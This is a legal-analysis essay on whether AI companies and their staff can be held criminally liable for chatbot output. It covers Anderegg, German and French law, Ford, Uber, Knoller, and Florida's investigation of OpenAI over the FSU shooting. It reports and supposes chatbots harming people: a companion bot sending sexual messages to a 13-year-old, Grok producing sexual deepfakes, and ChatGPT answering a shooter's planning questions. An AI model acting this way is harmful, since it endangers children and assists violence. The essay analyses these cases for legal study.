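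Willful blindness is even more useful for proving knowledge of the child's age. If a 13-year-old types her age, a simple program could detect it. A manager who rejects such a program because the company would then have to remove paying users has arguably taken a deliberate step to avoid knowing. But companies also have innocent reasons not to read private conversations, and the federal law that requires online services to report child-abuse images they discover does not require them to monitor their users. It is also hard to describe a company that runs extensive tests as willfully blind.

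*Smith* rules out the remaining option, which is to require no knowledge at all of the material's content. Legislatures have more freedom over age, and Florida's harmful-communication offence already removes ignorance of the child's age as a defence. The New York law in *Ginsberg* took a middle position. It required only that the seller had reason to look more closely at material he could reasonably examine, and it excused an honest mistake about age only if he had made a reasonable attempt to check. The Supreme Court accepted this partly because New York's courts had read the law as reaching only people who were in some way aware of what they were selling. So a state can probably convict someone who lacked full knowledge of the words, but it must still require some awareness.

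### United States v. Anderegg

Knowledge is much easier to prove when the defendant is the user. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram account that had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated child-abuse images. According to Lee (2026), the sender in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* had also explained to the minor how he made such images by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an image generator that users can run on their own computers. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI.

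Prosecutors allege that Anderegg added components to the program so that it could produce sexual images, wrote prompts for what he wanted, and used further prompts to keep adults out of the pictures. He allegedly made hundreds of images this way. If so, he knew what kind of picture the software would produce, although he could not have predicted every detail. The government concedes that no real child appears in the images.

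He faces charges of producing and distributing obscene images of minors and of transferring such images to a child under 16. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed a fourth charge, for possession, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The Court recognised an exception for child-abuse images in 1990, but that exception rests on the harm to the real children in them. Peterson left the other charges in place.

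The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed with Peterson. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion. The government argued that abusers could use generated images to groom children, the images might make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and it is becoming harder to prove that an image shows a real child. Judge John Lee answered that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. He had "some misgivings" about applying a decision from that era to modern image generators, but lower courts must follow it.

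In a separate opinion, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. He noted, although the government had not raised the point, that researchers had found hundreds of real child-abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for generated images might also create demand for real ones to train on. This could matter to developers, because the 2002 decision depended on generated images having no direct connection to the abuse of real children. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (November 2026), Calvert also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The ruling leaves the production, distribution and transfer charges for the trial court.

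The decision does little to protect AI companies, because it covers private possession at home and gives nobody a right to make or distribute obscene images. Anderegg also ran the software on his own laptop, so the court had no reason to consider who "produces" an image when a user types the prompt and a company's servers generate it. If the company produces the image, the prosecutor still has to find someone there who knew about it.

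### Germany: what the provider accepted

Under German law, a case against that provider would focus on a particular person. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who could be guilty if a user deliberately generated child-abuse images with someone else's model. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed a basic scenario separately. They then changed one feature at a time, such as whether the provider hosts the model or offers it for download, and settled their disagreements in joint sessions.

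Only human beings can commit crimes in Germany, so the company cannot be a defendant. Carelessness is not enough for this offence. The user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model can be guilty of aiding the user, but only if that person acted intentionally.

Intent in German law, however, includes conditional intent, which roughly means seeing that a result is possible and accepting it. That is closer to American recklessness than to knowledge. A German prosecutor would not need to show that the provider knew about a particular image, and could focus on how the provider responded to the risk.

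The safeguards are usually the best evidence of whether the provider accepted the risk. If the provider uses state-of-the-art moderation and the remaining risk is tolerable, the study considers a conviction for aiding unlikely. Missing or outdated safeguards can suggest that the provider accepted the risk, as can a decision to reject safeguards because of their cost. Safeguards on a downloadable model have to be up to date when a user downloads it, while those on a hosted model have to be up to date at every request, since the provider could improve them at any time. This largely removes the timing problem American prosecutors face, because a host is still making decisions about safeguards after launch.

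The study's most surprising conclusion is that terms of use forbidding users to generate child-abuse images do not protect the provider, and that a prosecutor could use them as proof that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The argument is convincing about foresight but less so about acceptance, because people generally forbid things they do not accept. A seriously enforced ban is evidence against intent, though this reasoning does not extend to a ban that nobody enforces.

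It is not entirely clear who at a company would face trial. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say the company's legal representative, rather than its developers, may be liable, but they also warn that liability could extend to any contributor whose actions enabled the misuse. A provider who knowingly sells user data containing such images could become a main offender. Germany can prosecute these offences wherever they take place, so moving the servers abroad would not prevent prosecution.

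A loose German precedent dates from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an internet provider, a two-year suspended sentence because users had reached child-abuse material through its service. A higher court overturned the judgment the following year, but no law settled providers' legal position until 2007. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal proceedings against a generative-AI provider, although French prosecutors were already looking into one by then.

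### France: the investigation of X and Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that users of his social network X can ask for text and pictures. The Paris prosecutor was already investigating X over suspected algorithm manipulation and improper data extraction when two French members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, complained on 2 January 2026 that Grok had generated thousands of sexual deepfakes without the consent of the people shown and posted them on X. The prosecutor added the complaint to the existing investigation, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, and said that the deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000.

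On 3 February French police and Europol searched X's Paris office. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), citing Deutsche Welle, reported that the allegations included sexualised images of children and women, and Holocaust denial by the chatbot. The prosecutor listed complicity in possessing and distributing child-abuse images among the suspected offences. X denied wrongdoing.

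Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, a status for suspects that does not necessarily lead to a trial. In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026).

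Unlike a German prosecutor, the Paris prosecutor can pursue companies and executives together. But complicity in French law means knowingly helping someone else commit an offence, so the prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge. That should be easier for Grok than for a companion app, because users asked for the images, the images appeared on X's own network, and members of parliament complained about them publicly. After those complaints, anyone in charge would find it hard to claim they did not know what kind of pictures Grok was producing, so the dispute would be about what they did next and how quickly.

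### Charging the companion-app case

The conversation with the 13-year-old was private and contained only text, so section 1466A does not apply. If she had sent the bot a sexual photograph, the company might have had a real child-abuse image on its servers, which other federal laws would cover. But receiving or possessing such an image is a crime only if done knowingly, so a charge would be weak if no employee knew about the file.

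Section 1470 covers text, and the girl was under 16. The prosecutor would first have to persuade a jury that the messages were obscene, which is a much higher threshold than "sexual". The red-team testers counted breaches of the behaviour policy and did not apply the Miller test, so their results do not settle whether the messages were obscene. If 30 of the 120 failures were explicit enough to be obscene, the relevant rate would be 3% of conversations, and the prosecutor would need the transcripts to establish it.

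The test helps the prosecution in one way, because all 1,000 simulated users were minors. A product head who read the results therefore knew that the bot wrote sexual messages specifically to children. This connects the content with the recipient's age, at least as a category, though the prosecutor would also have to check how many of the simulated minors were under 16. Even so, a court would have to accept general knowledge in place of knowledge of the particular messages and the particular girl. A conviction based on the launch decision alone seems unlikely.

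Events after the launch could change that. Suppose a moderator reads the girl's conversation on Monday, sees her age and reports the conversation to the product head, who leaves the bot running. On Tuesday the bot sends her similar messages. Nobody has read them, but the product head knows that a particular 13-year-old is receiving them and what they are like. The prosecutor no longer has to rely on statistics, although it is debatable whether the product head "transfers" messages by failing to stop them.

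The German approach would focus on the missing filter. The product head saw the risk and rejected an available safeguard because people would have used the app less, which is fairly good evidence of acceptance. But no user set out to commit a crime, so the product head had no main offender to aid. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues mention a separate youth-protection offence of making harmful media available to minors, which might fit better. They leave open whether simply releasing a model to the public counts.

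A state law like New York's in *Ginsberg* looks like the most promising American option if the girl paid for the app. The messages only have to be harmful to minors, and reason to know is enough. If the company made no attempt to check ages, it could not rely on an honest mistake about hers. Its best argument would be that the law covers only material the seller could reasonably examine, and that no employee can examine a reply that takes two seconds to write. The prosecutor would answer that the filter could have examined the replies, and that the product head chose to launch without it.

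## Looking for an offence that needs no intent

Enticement and the federal obscenity offences require knowledge, and nobody at the company in the invented case knew what the bot was writing to the girl. A prosecutor might therefore look for an offence that requires only recklessness, negligence or a responsible position in the company. Such offences exist, but legislatures wrote most of them for deaths, serious injuries and dangerous goods, so their other elements are often harder to prove in a case like this.

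### What the prosecutor still has to prove

Recklessness, unlike negligence, still requires proof that the defendant noticed the danger. A few offences require only that the defendant had the power to prevent the violation.

If the offence includes a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. This means that the result would not have happened without the conduct, and that the connection between them is not too remote or accidental. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless defendant is normally responsible only for the kind of harm they knew they were risking. Suppose a company knows that its bot gives bad advice about medicines, and a user takes his own life after the bot ends their imaginary romance. The company did not know about the risk that led to his death.

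A charge based on a failure to act also requires a legal duty to act, which can come from a statute, a contract, a family relationship or having created the danger. The last is the most relevant to a company that learns its bot is harming children and leaves it running.

### Ford, Uber and Knoller

Indiana prosecutors tested a recklessness charge against a manufacturer in *State v. Ford Motor Co.* On 10 August 1978 a van hit the back of a Ford Pinto. The car burst into flames, and Judy Ulrich, her sister Lynn and their cousin Donna died. A grand jury charged Ford with reckless homicide, alleging among other things that the company had recklessly approved the car's design.

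The prosecution's main witness was Harley Copp, a former senior Ford engineer. According to Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025), he testified that the car could protect its occupants in a rear collision at 40 to 50 mph, but that Ford had designed the fuel tank to withstand only 20 mph, to save money. The judge did not let the prosecutor show the jury Ford's tests on earlier Pintos, because the 1973 model had a different design. Epstein, who thought the prosecution a mistake, still calls this ruling questionable in *Is Pinto a Criminal?*. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (Waters, 2017) explains that the judge also narrowed the question of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow in carrying out a recall it had announced that June, so the case was no longer mainly about the car's design.

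Causation was also a problem for the prosecutors. According to *The Pinto Legacy*, by Becker, Jipson and Bruce, they put the difference in speed between the two vehicles at 15 to 35 mph, while Ford put it at more than 55. One of Ford's witnesses said that no car of that size at the time could have survived a 50 mph impact without leaking fuel. If Ford was right on both points, a better tank might not have saved anyone.

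Ford also argued that the Pinto was an ordinary small car, which mattered because recklessness requires a gross departure from normal standards. *Polishing up the Pinto*, a 2005 article on blame and risk, cites a trial exhibit showing 7.0 fatal fire accidents a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for compact and subcompact cars generally. But a later comparison in the same article, limited to fires after rear-end collisions, put the Pinto's death rate about 22% above that of similar cars.

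The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal and, on the fourth day, cleared Ford unanimously. *Ford found innocent in Pinto homicide case* (The Michigan Daily, 1980) quotes the foreman as saying, "We were waiting for more evidence." According to Waters, jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not enough to convict it of homicide. The acquittal therefore doesn't show that a design decision can never be criminally reckless.

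Uber never went to court over the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was watching a television show on her phone. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reports that the car's automatic braking was off to reduce the chance of erratic behaviour, so Vasquez had to do the braking.

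The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly, and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation usually works. But the county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

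Just Security takes the decision as a sign that charges against a technology company require clear foreseeability or disregard of known risks. That is plausible, but no reasons are on record, and the prosecutor may instead have doubted that a jury would blame the company when the driver had been watching television.

*People v. Knoller*, a Supreme Court of California decision, concerned two very large dogs, Bane and Hera, that Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept in a San Francisco apartment. The court's opinion lists the warnings they had. The previous keeper told Knoller that the dogs had killed sheep. A veterinarian wrote that they were untrained and would be "a liability in any household". In under a year there were about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. A neighbour suggested muzzles, and a dog trainer recommended training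 and a choke collar, but the couple ignored the advice. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane. On 26 January 2001 she took him through the building without a muzzle, and he killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple.

The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. He was sure she had known the dogs would badly hurt somebody, but not that she had known they were likely to kill. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court held that the charge required her to know she was endangering someone's life and to consciously disregard that danger. She did not need to know that death was highly probable, but knowing about a risk of serious injury was not enough. This test is stricter than ordinary recklessness. Another judge then reinstated the conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life, according to the ABA Journal's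 *Ex-Lawyer Sentenced to 15 Years to Life in Dog Mauling*.

| Case | Warnings | Available precautions | How the harm followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | An engineer's doubts and crash tests, some of which the jury never saw | A safer tank or a faster recall | Another driver's van hit the car at a disputed speed | Acquittal |
| Uber | Weak risk assessment, which the NTSB identified afterwards | Automatic braking and closer supervision of drivers | The safety driver was not watching the road | No charge against Uber; the driver pleaded guilty |
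| Knoller | About 30 incidents with the same two dogs, and direct advice | Muzzles and training | Knoller took the dog into the hallway herself | Murder conviction |

The specificity of the warnings and the directness of the harm explain the results better than the availability of precautions, since all three defendants could have taken some. Knoller had seen these particular dogs attack, and nobody else's mistake came between her decision and the death. In the other two cases, a driver took much of the blame.

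Noel's role was closer to an executive's. The jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter even though he was not at home during the attack. The trial judge thought him more culpable than his wife because he had left her with a dog he knew she could not control. The Supreme Court still considered it legitimate to charge him with a less serious crime than her, because her decision to take the dog out was the immediate cause of death.

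### Endangering a child

The girl in the companion-app case did not die, so homicide law does not apply. Endangerment offences punish creating a danger, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that the harm occurred. The Model Penal Code's general version, reckless endangerment, covers only danger of death or serious bodily injury. Sexual messages from a bot may lead to either, but a prosecutor could not assume that they would.

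Child-endangerment laws often cover a wider range of harm, and the main question is who has a duty to protect the child. The Model Penal Code limits the offence to parents, guardians and others "supervising the welfare of a child" who knowingly violate a duty of care. An app that chats with a teenager does not obviously supervise her welfare. A prosecutor would have a better argument against a company that advertised its bot to parents as a tutor or babysitter.

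Some courts have interpreted supervision broadly. In *Commonwealth v. Lynn* (2015), a church official had assigned a priest with a known history of abuse to a parish, where the priest abused a boy the official had never met. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the official could be guilty because his job included protecting children from abusive priests, although another court later ordered a new trial for unrelated reasons. A safety manager whose job is to protect young users is in a somewhat similar position. But it would be perverse if a company could shield its staff from prosecution by not employing a child-safety manager.

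New York's endangerment statute does not require proof of a duty to the child, at least when the defendant has acted rather than failed to act. It applies to anyone who knowingly acts in a way likely to injure the physical, mental or moral welfare of a child under 17. In *People v. Johnson* (2000), the state's highest court upheld the conviction of a man who had attacked a woman while her children listened from another room. The prosecution had to show only that he was aware his conduct was likely to harm the children, not that he directed it at them. This could help a prosecutor whose case rests on the launch of a product, which is not aimed at any particular child. New Hampshire has gone further and expressly extended its endangerment offence to chatbots.

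### Officers who answer for their position

Federal food and drug law goes further. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that repackaged medicines and shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. He had no personal part in the shipments, but in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had preferred to place the risk on people with the power to prevent such violations, because the public could not protect itself.

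The Court set out the limits of this responsible-officer doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him, and his staff assured him that they were dealing with the problem. A later inspection found more contamination. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction. The government had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

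Park's fine was only $250, but the doctrine can lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had spread salmonella. One judge in the majority stressed that the two men had been negligent, and that he was not approving prison for people who had done nothing wrong.

The doctrine would fit the product head in the companion-app case well, because the product head could have delayed the launch. The safety lead, who asked for a delay but could not impose one, would probably have a defence. But the doctrine only determines who is responsible for a violation. It would still need an offence that requires no guilty state of mind, and Congress has not created one for chatbot output. Nor could Congress remove the mental element from the obscenity offences, because *Smith v. California* requires some awareness of what the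 material contains.

### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 makes a company guilty of an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's failings must be a substantial element of the breach. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected, and the jury may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the company encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it.

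Prosecutors therefore no longer have to find one senior person who is guilty of manslaughter, which was very difficult in large companies. The jury can combine a rushed launch, an ignored safety report and an understaffed team, even if different managers were responsible for each. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and individuals cannot be guilty of the offence, even as accomplices. The first company convicted, in 2011, was a small engineering firm, after a trench collapsed on a young geologist.

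The Act covers the supply of goods and services, so it could in principle cover an AI product. But it applies only to deaths. If a child took her own life after talking to a bot, the company would argue that her own act, rather than its management, had caused her death. That argument would be weaker if the bot had encouraged her and the company had known that it did this. The Act would not apply to the companion-app case, because nobody died.

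### Extending these offences to AI

The Uber case gives supporters of such an extension a good argument. The NTSB criticised the company's organisation, but only the driver was convicted. Waters makes a related point about Ford, drawing on the sociologists Lee and Ermann. They argued in 1999 that nobody there had consciously decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the decision emerged from the habits of the company and the industry. If companies usually cause harm in this way, prosecutors who look for one guilty mind will often fail to find it. AI development involves many teams, and the company is usually the only party able to retrain the model or add a filter.

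The objection to convicting people without proof of blame is that it punishes accidents. A careful person can still cause harm through bad luck, and a conviction carries a stigma as well as a penalty. Epstein raised a subtler version of this concern about the Pinto. Civil courts expect manufacturers to weigh the cost of each precaution against the injuries it would prevent, which means accepting that some injuries will happen. He thought it wrong to require that calculation in civil law and then treat it as proof of recklessness in a criminal trial. He also thought that manufacturers have no fair notice of what is illegal if a jury can invent its own safety standard, and he preferred civil fines for breaches of published standards.

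His argument about notice is the stronger one. Engineers can comply with a published requirement for age checks, but they can hardly comply with an instruction to be as safe as a future jury would like. His argument about trade-offs goes too far, because he would convict only if people at Ford had believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. A manager who sincerely thinks that a small gain in sales justifies a few passengers being burned would then escape conviction. The usual rule is better because it requires the defendant to know about the risk but lets the jury decide whether taking it was justified.

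An offence modelled on the 2007 Act and limited to gross failures would largely answer the objection about accidents. A version of the responsible-officer doctrine for AI would be harder to defend, because keeping rats out of a warehouse is difficult but possible, while nobody yet knows how to build a language model that never produces a forbidden reply. A strict rule would be fairer if it punished executives for omitting a safeguard the law specified rather than for every bad output.

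### What a 12% failure rate shows

Suppose the product head in the companion-app case had read that the bot failed in 120 of 1,000 simulated conversations with minors. With that many tests, the margin of error from chance is only about two percentage points either way. But that margin applies only to conversations like those in the test, where the testers were trying to make the bot misbehave. Real children spend much of their time talking about school, games and friends.

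Suppose 5% of real conversations with minors resemble the tests and fail at the same 12% rate, while the other 95% fail once in a thousand. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.7%, roughly a seventeenth of the test rate. The true rate could also be higher than the test rate. A lonely teenager may talk to the bot every night for months, and a 20-message test would miss anything that goes wrong later. The failure rates in Meta's internal tests could differ from real rates for the same reasons.

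A prosecutor who told the jury that the bot abused one child in eight would therefore be misusing the figure. But recklessness does not depend on an exact rate. At 0.7%, 10,000 conversations with minors would still produce about 70 failures, and the filter would prevent nearly 60 of them if it worked as well as it had in testing. The product head learned from the results what kind of harm to expect, who would suffer it, and how to prevent most of it, which is a more specific warning than general doubts about safety. There is also no careless driver to share the blame, because the company's own product wrote the messages.

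Knoller still had more warning than the product head. The dogs had already bitten people, whereas the failures in the tests harmed nobody, and the product head could say that the tests were deliberately extreme. That defence would be much weaker after the first few complaints from real parents. Refusing to test would also be legally risky for a company. Even Epstein accepted that a manufacturer who declined to run safety tests out of utter indifference to its customers could be guilty of reckless disregard.

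The prosecutor would also have to prove that the missing filter would have prevented the failure in this girl's case. The filter prevented 100 of 120 failures in the tests, or 83%, which on its own leaves reasonable doubt about whether it would have prevented hers. An expert can, however, run the saved conversation through the filter and see whether it blocks the messages. If the charge is launching the bot at all, causation is even easier to prove, because the conversation would not have happened without the launch.

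So there is a respectable case that the product head was reckless. It is harder to find an offence that fits, because reckless endangerment requires a danger of death or serious injury. New York's child-endangerment law covers harm to a child's mental or moral welfare, but it applies only if the product head knew that such harm was likely. At a failure rate of 0.7%, harm was unlikely in any one conversation but almost certain across 10,000. The prosecutor's best chance would be to persuade the court that the relevant conduct was the launch.

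## Charging the company as an accomplice to a user's crime

When a user plans a killing with a chatbot's help, a human wanted the crime to happen, unlike in the companion-app case. The user is guilty in the ordinary way, and the prosecutor can ask whether the company is also guilty as an accomplice because its product helped. The obstacle is that an accomplice must have meant to help.

### The Florida investigation of OpenAI

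On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded six others near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that the suspect, student Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The trial should start in June 2027, eight months later than planned, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

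Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that the evidence includes more than 200 messages with OpenAI's ChatGPT. No jury has heard this evidence yet, but prosecutors say that Ikner asked which gun and ammunition to use, and when and where on campus he would find the most people, and that the chatbot answered. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that he also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The Nightly's *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect* describes messages, obtained by the New York Times, in which he asked on the day of the attack how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State.

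Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI in early April 2026. On 21 April he said the state had also opened a criminal investigation, which he admitted was "uncharted territory", as WKMG ClickOrlando's *Florida’s probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting* (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the legal theory. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that is then committed or attempted may be a principal, just as responsible as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said his prosecutors had told him they would charge a person with murder for giving Ikner the same answers.

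His office subpoenaed OpenAI the same day. It demanded:

- all policies and internal training materials from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on users' threats to harm others, on their threats to harm themselves, and on cooperating with law enforcement, including the reporting of possible past, present or future crimes, with the date of every change;
- organisation charts showing executives, directors, department heads or senior managers on 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025, the day of the shooting;
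- a list of all employees working on ChatGPT on those three dates, with their departments and roles;
- everything OpenAI had published about the shooting, including press releases and interviews.

Investigators can use the charts and the dates of changes to work out who was in charge when each version of a policy applied. The phrase "training materials" is ambiguous. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) took the subpoenas to concern how OpenAI trains its language model, but the phrase could equally mean manuals for staff who deal with threatening messages. The published list omits internal emails and safety-test results, which would usually be better evidence of what people at a company wanted or knew.

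OpenAI had until 1 May to respond. In a statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the company called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible. It said that after learning of the attack, it found an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to law enforcement. It also said that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes.

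Uthmeier later extended the investigation to the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT. On 1 June he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in civil court for deceptive trade practices. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the criminal investigation as ongoing. In September Uthmeier was proposing new criminal penalties for AI companies, and his office was still trying to establish how much OpenAI's executives had known and what "intentionality" there was. As of early December 2026, no charges against OpenAI or its employees had been reported.

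### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier's comparison with a person is right about the act of helping. Words can make someone an accomplice, and a friend who tells a killer when a building will be full has helped him, even if the killer could have looked it up. An accomplice's help need not be indispensable, so OpenAI's point that the information was public is a weak answer on the act. It is more relevant to purpose, because people share public information for many innocent reasons.

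But a person who gave the same answers would not be guilty of murder for that alone. A shop assistant who explains ammunition to a customer is not an accomplice if the customer goes on to kill someone, and neither is a receptionist who tells a caller when the student union is busy. Either would be an accomplice only if they realised what the questions were for and answered them in order to help with the killing.

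Someone who had read Ikner's whole conversation probably would have realised what he was planning, because the questions about timing look more suspicious next to the ones about victims and publicity. If that person had kept answering, a jury could infer that they meant to help. Uthmeier's prosecutors presumably had such a person in mind. But the comparison adds a human reader who understood what was going on, as the attorneys general's 2025 letter about chatbots and children also did. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the messages before the shooting. In a civil suit over the attack, OpenAI has argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

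A prosecutor might reply that the model processed every message, so the information was inside OpenAI's systems all along. That is a reasonable criticism of the product, because people will ask why a system that can fluently answer a question about crowds could not connect it with the previous question. But to say that OpenAI should have built a better system is to accuse the company of carelessness.

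Uthmeier's description of the investigation mixes the two ideas. He said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what". What someone should have known is relevant to negligence, but it cannot show that they intended to help a killer. Legal experts quoted in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* thought the most plausible charges were recklessness or negligence, which are often misdemeanours. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, added that a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. Such documents would help prove recklessness, but would not show that anyone wanted Ikner to succeed.

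### How much intent an accomplice needs

Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires the helper to have had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The Supreme Court explained the similar federal rule in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014).

Justus Rosemond took part in a small marijuana deal. The buyer ran off with the drugs, and someone on the seller's side fired a gun. Prosecutors could not be sure who had fired, so they argued that Rosemond was guilty of the gun offence either as the gunman or as an accomplice. The Court held that an accomplice must act to further the crime and intend to facilitate it. Minor help with one part of the crime is enough, but the intent has to cover the whole crime. Rosemond was therefore guilty as an accomplice only if he knew about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away.

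Under this rule, someone at OpenAI would have to know that a user planned to shoot people, not just that he was asking about guns, and know it while the company could still refuse to answer.

*Rosemond* leaves open a question that matters a great deal to AI companies. The Court was willing to find intent where a person actively joins a crime knowing fully what it involves. In a footnote, it declined to say whether the same is true of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the weapon. A chatbot's operator is much more like the shop owner than like a member of Rosemond's group. Just Security concludes from other cases that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough, which seems the safer prediction.

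English law is harsher on the shop owner. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money. The Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of helping with one or more of several crimes, while believing that at least one of them will take place and that the act will help. The person need not know which crime it will be. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hold that belief about its chatbot on the day it launches. The Act provides a defence for people who acted reasonably, and a company with ordinary safeguards would rely heavily on it.

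*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the Supreme Court's main decision on technology companies as accomplices, although it was a civil case. After a gunman from the Islamic State group killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the federal Antiterrorism Act, which allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain terrorist attacks. The family argued that the group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts, and that the companies knew this but removed too little of the group's content.

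The Court rejected the claim unanimously. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and found that the companies had treated the group like any other user. Their algorithms matched posts to people's interests regardless of what the posts contained. The companies had also failed to remove material, but failing to act is not assistance unless there is a duty to act. *Taamneh* is a civil ruling, so it does not define the criminal test. But the Court drew on the criminal law of accomplices, and a prosecutor is unlikely to face an easier test than a civil plaintiff.

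In 2025 the Court took a similar view of gun makers. Mexico had accused them of continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court held unanimously that this was not enough to show that the manufacturers had aided the illegal sales.

Florida's facts are better for a prosecutor than those in *Taamneh* in two ways. Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT about the attack he went on to commit, whereas the family in *Taamneh* could not connect the platforms to the specific nightclub attack. ChatGPT also wrote its own answers, while Twitter mostly carried other people's words. Neither difference shows that OpenAI intended to help Ikner. OpenAI knew that some of its users would be violent, but Twitter similarly knew that some of its users were terrorists, and the Court did not treat that general knowledge as participation.

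### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions show what, beyond knowledge of a user's crime, can establish a purpose to assist it. Backpage was a classified-advertising website that the Justice Department seized in 2018, calling it the leading online forum for prostitution adverts. Prosecutors charged seven people connected to the site with offences including facilitating prostitution under the Travel Act. That offence is separate from accomplice liability, but it requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity, which is close to the intent an accomplice needs.

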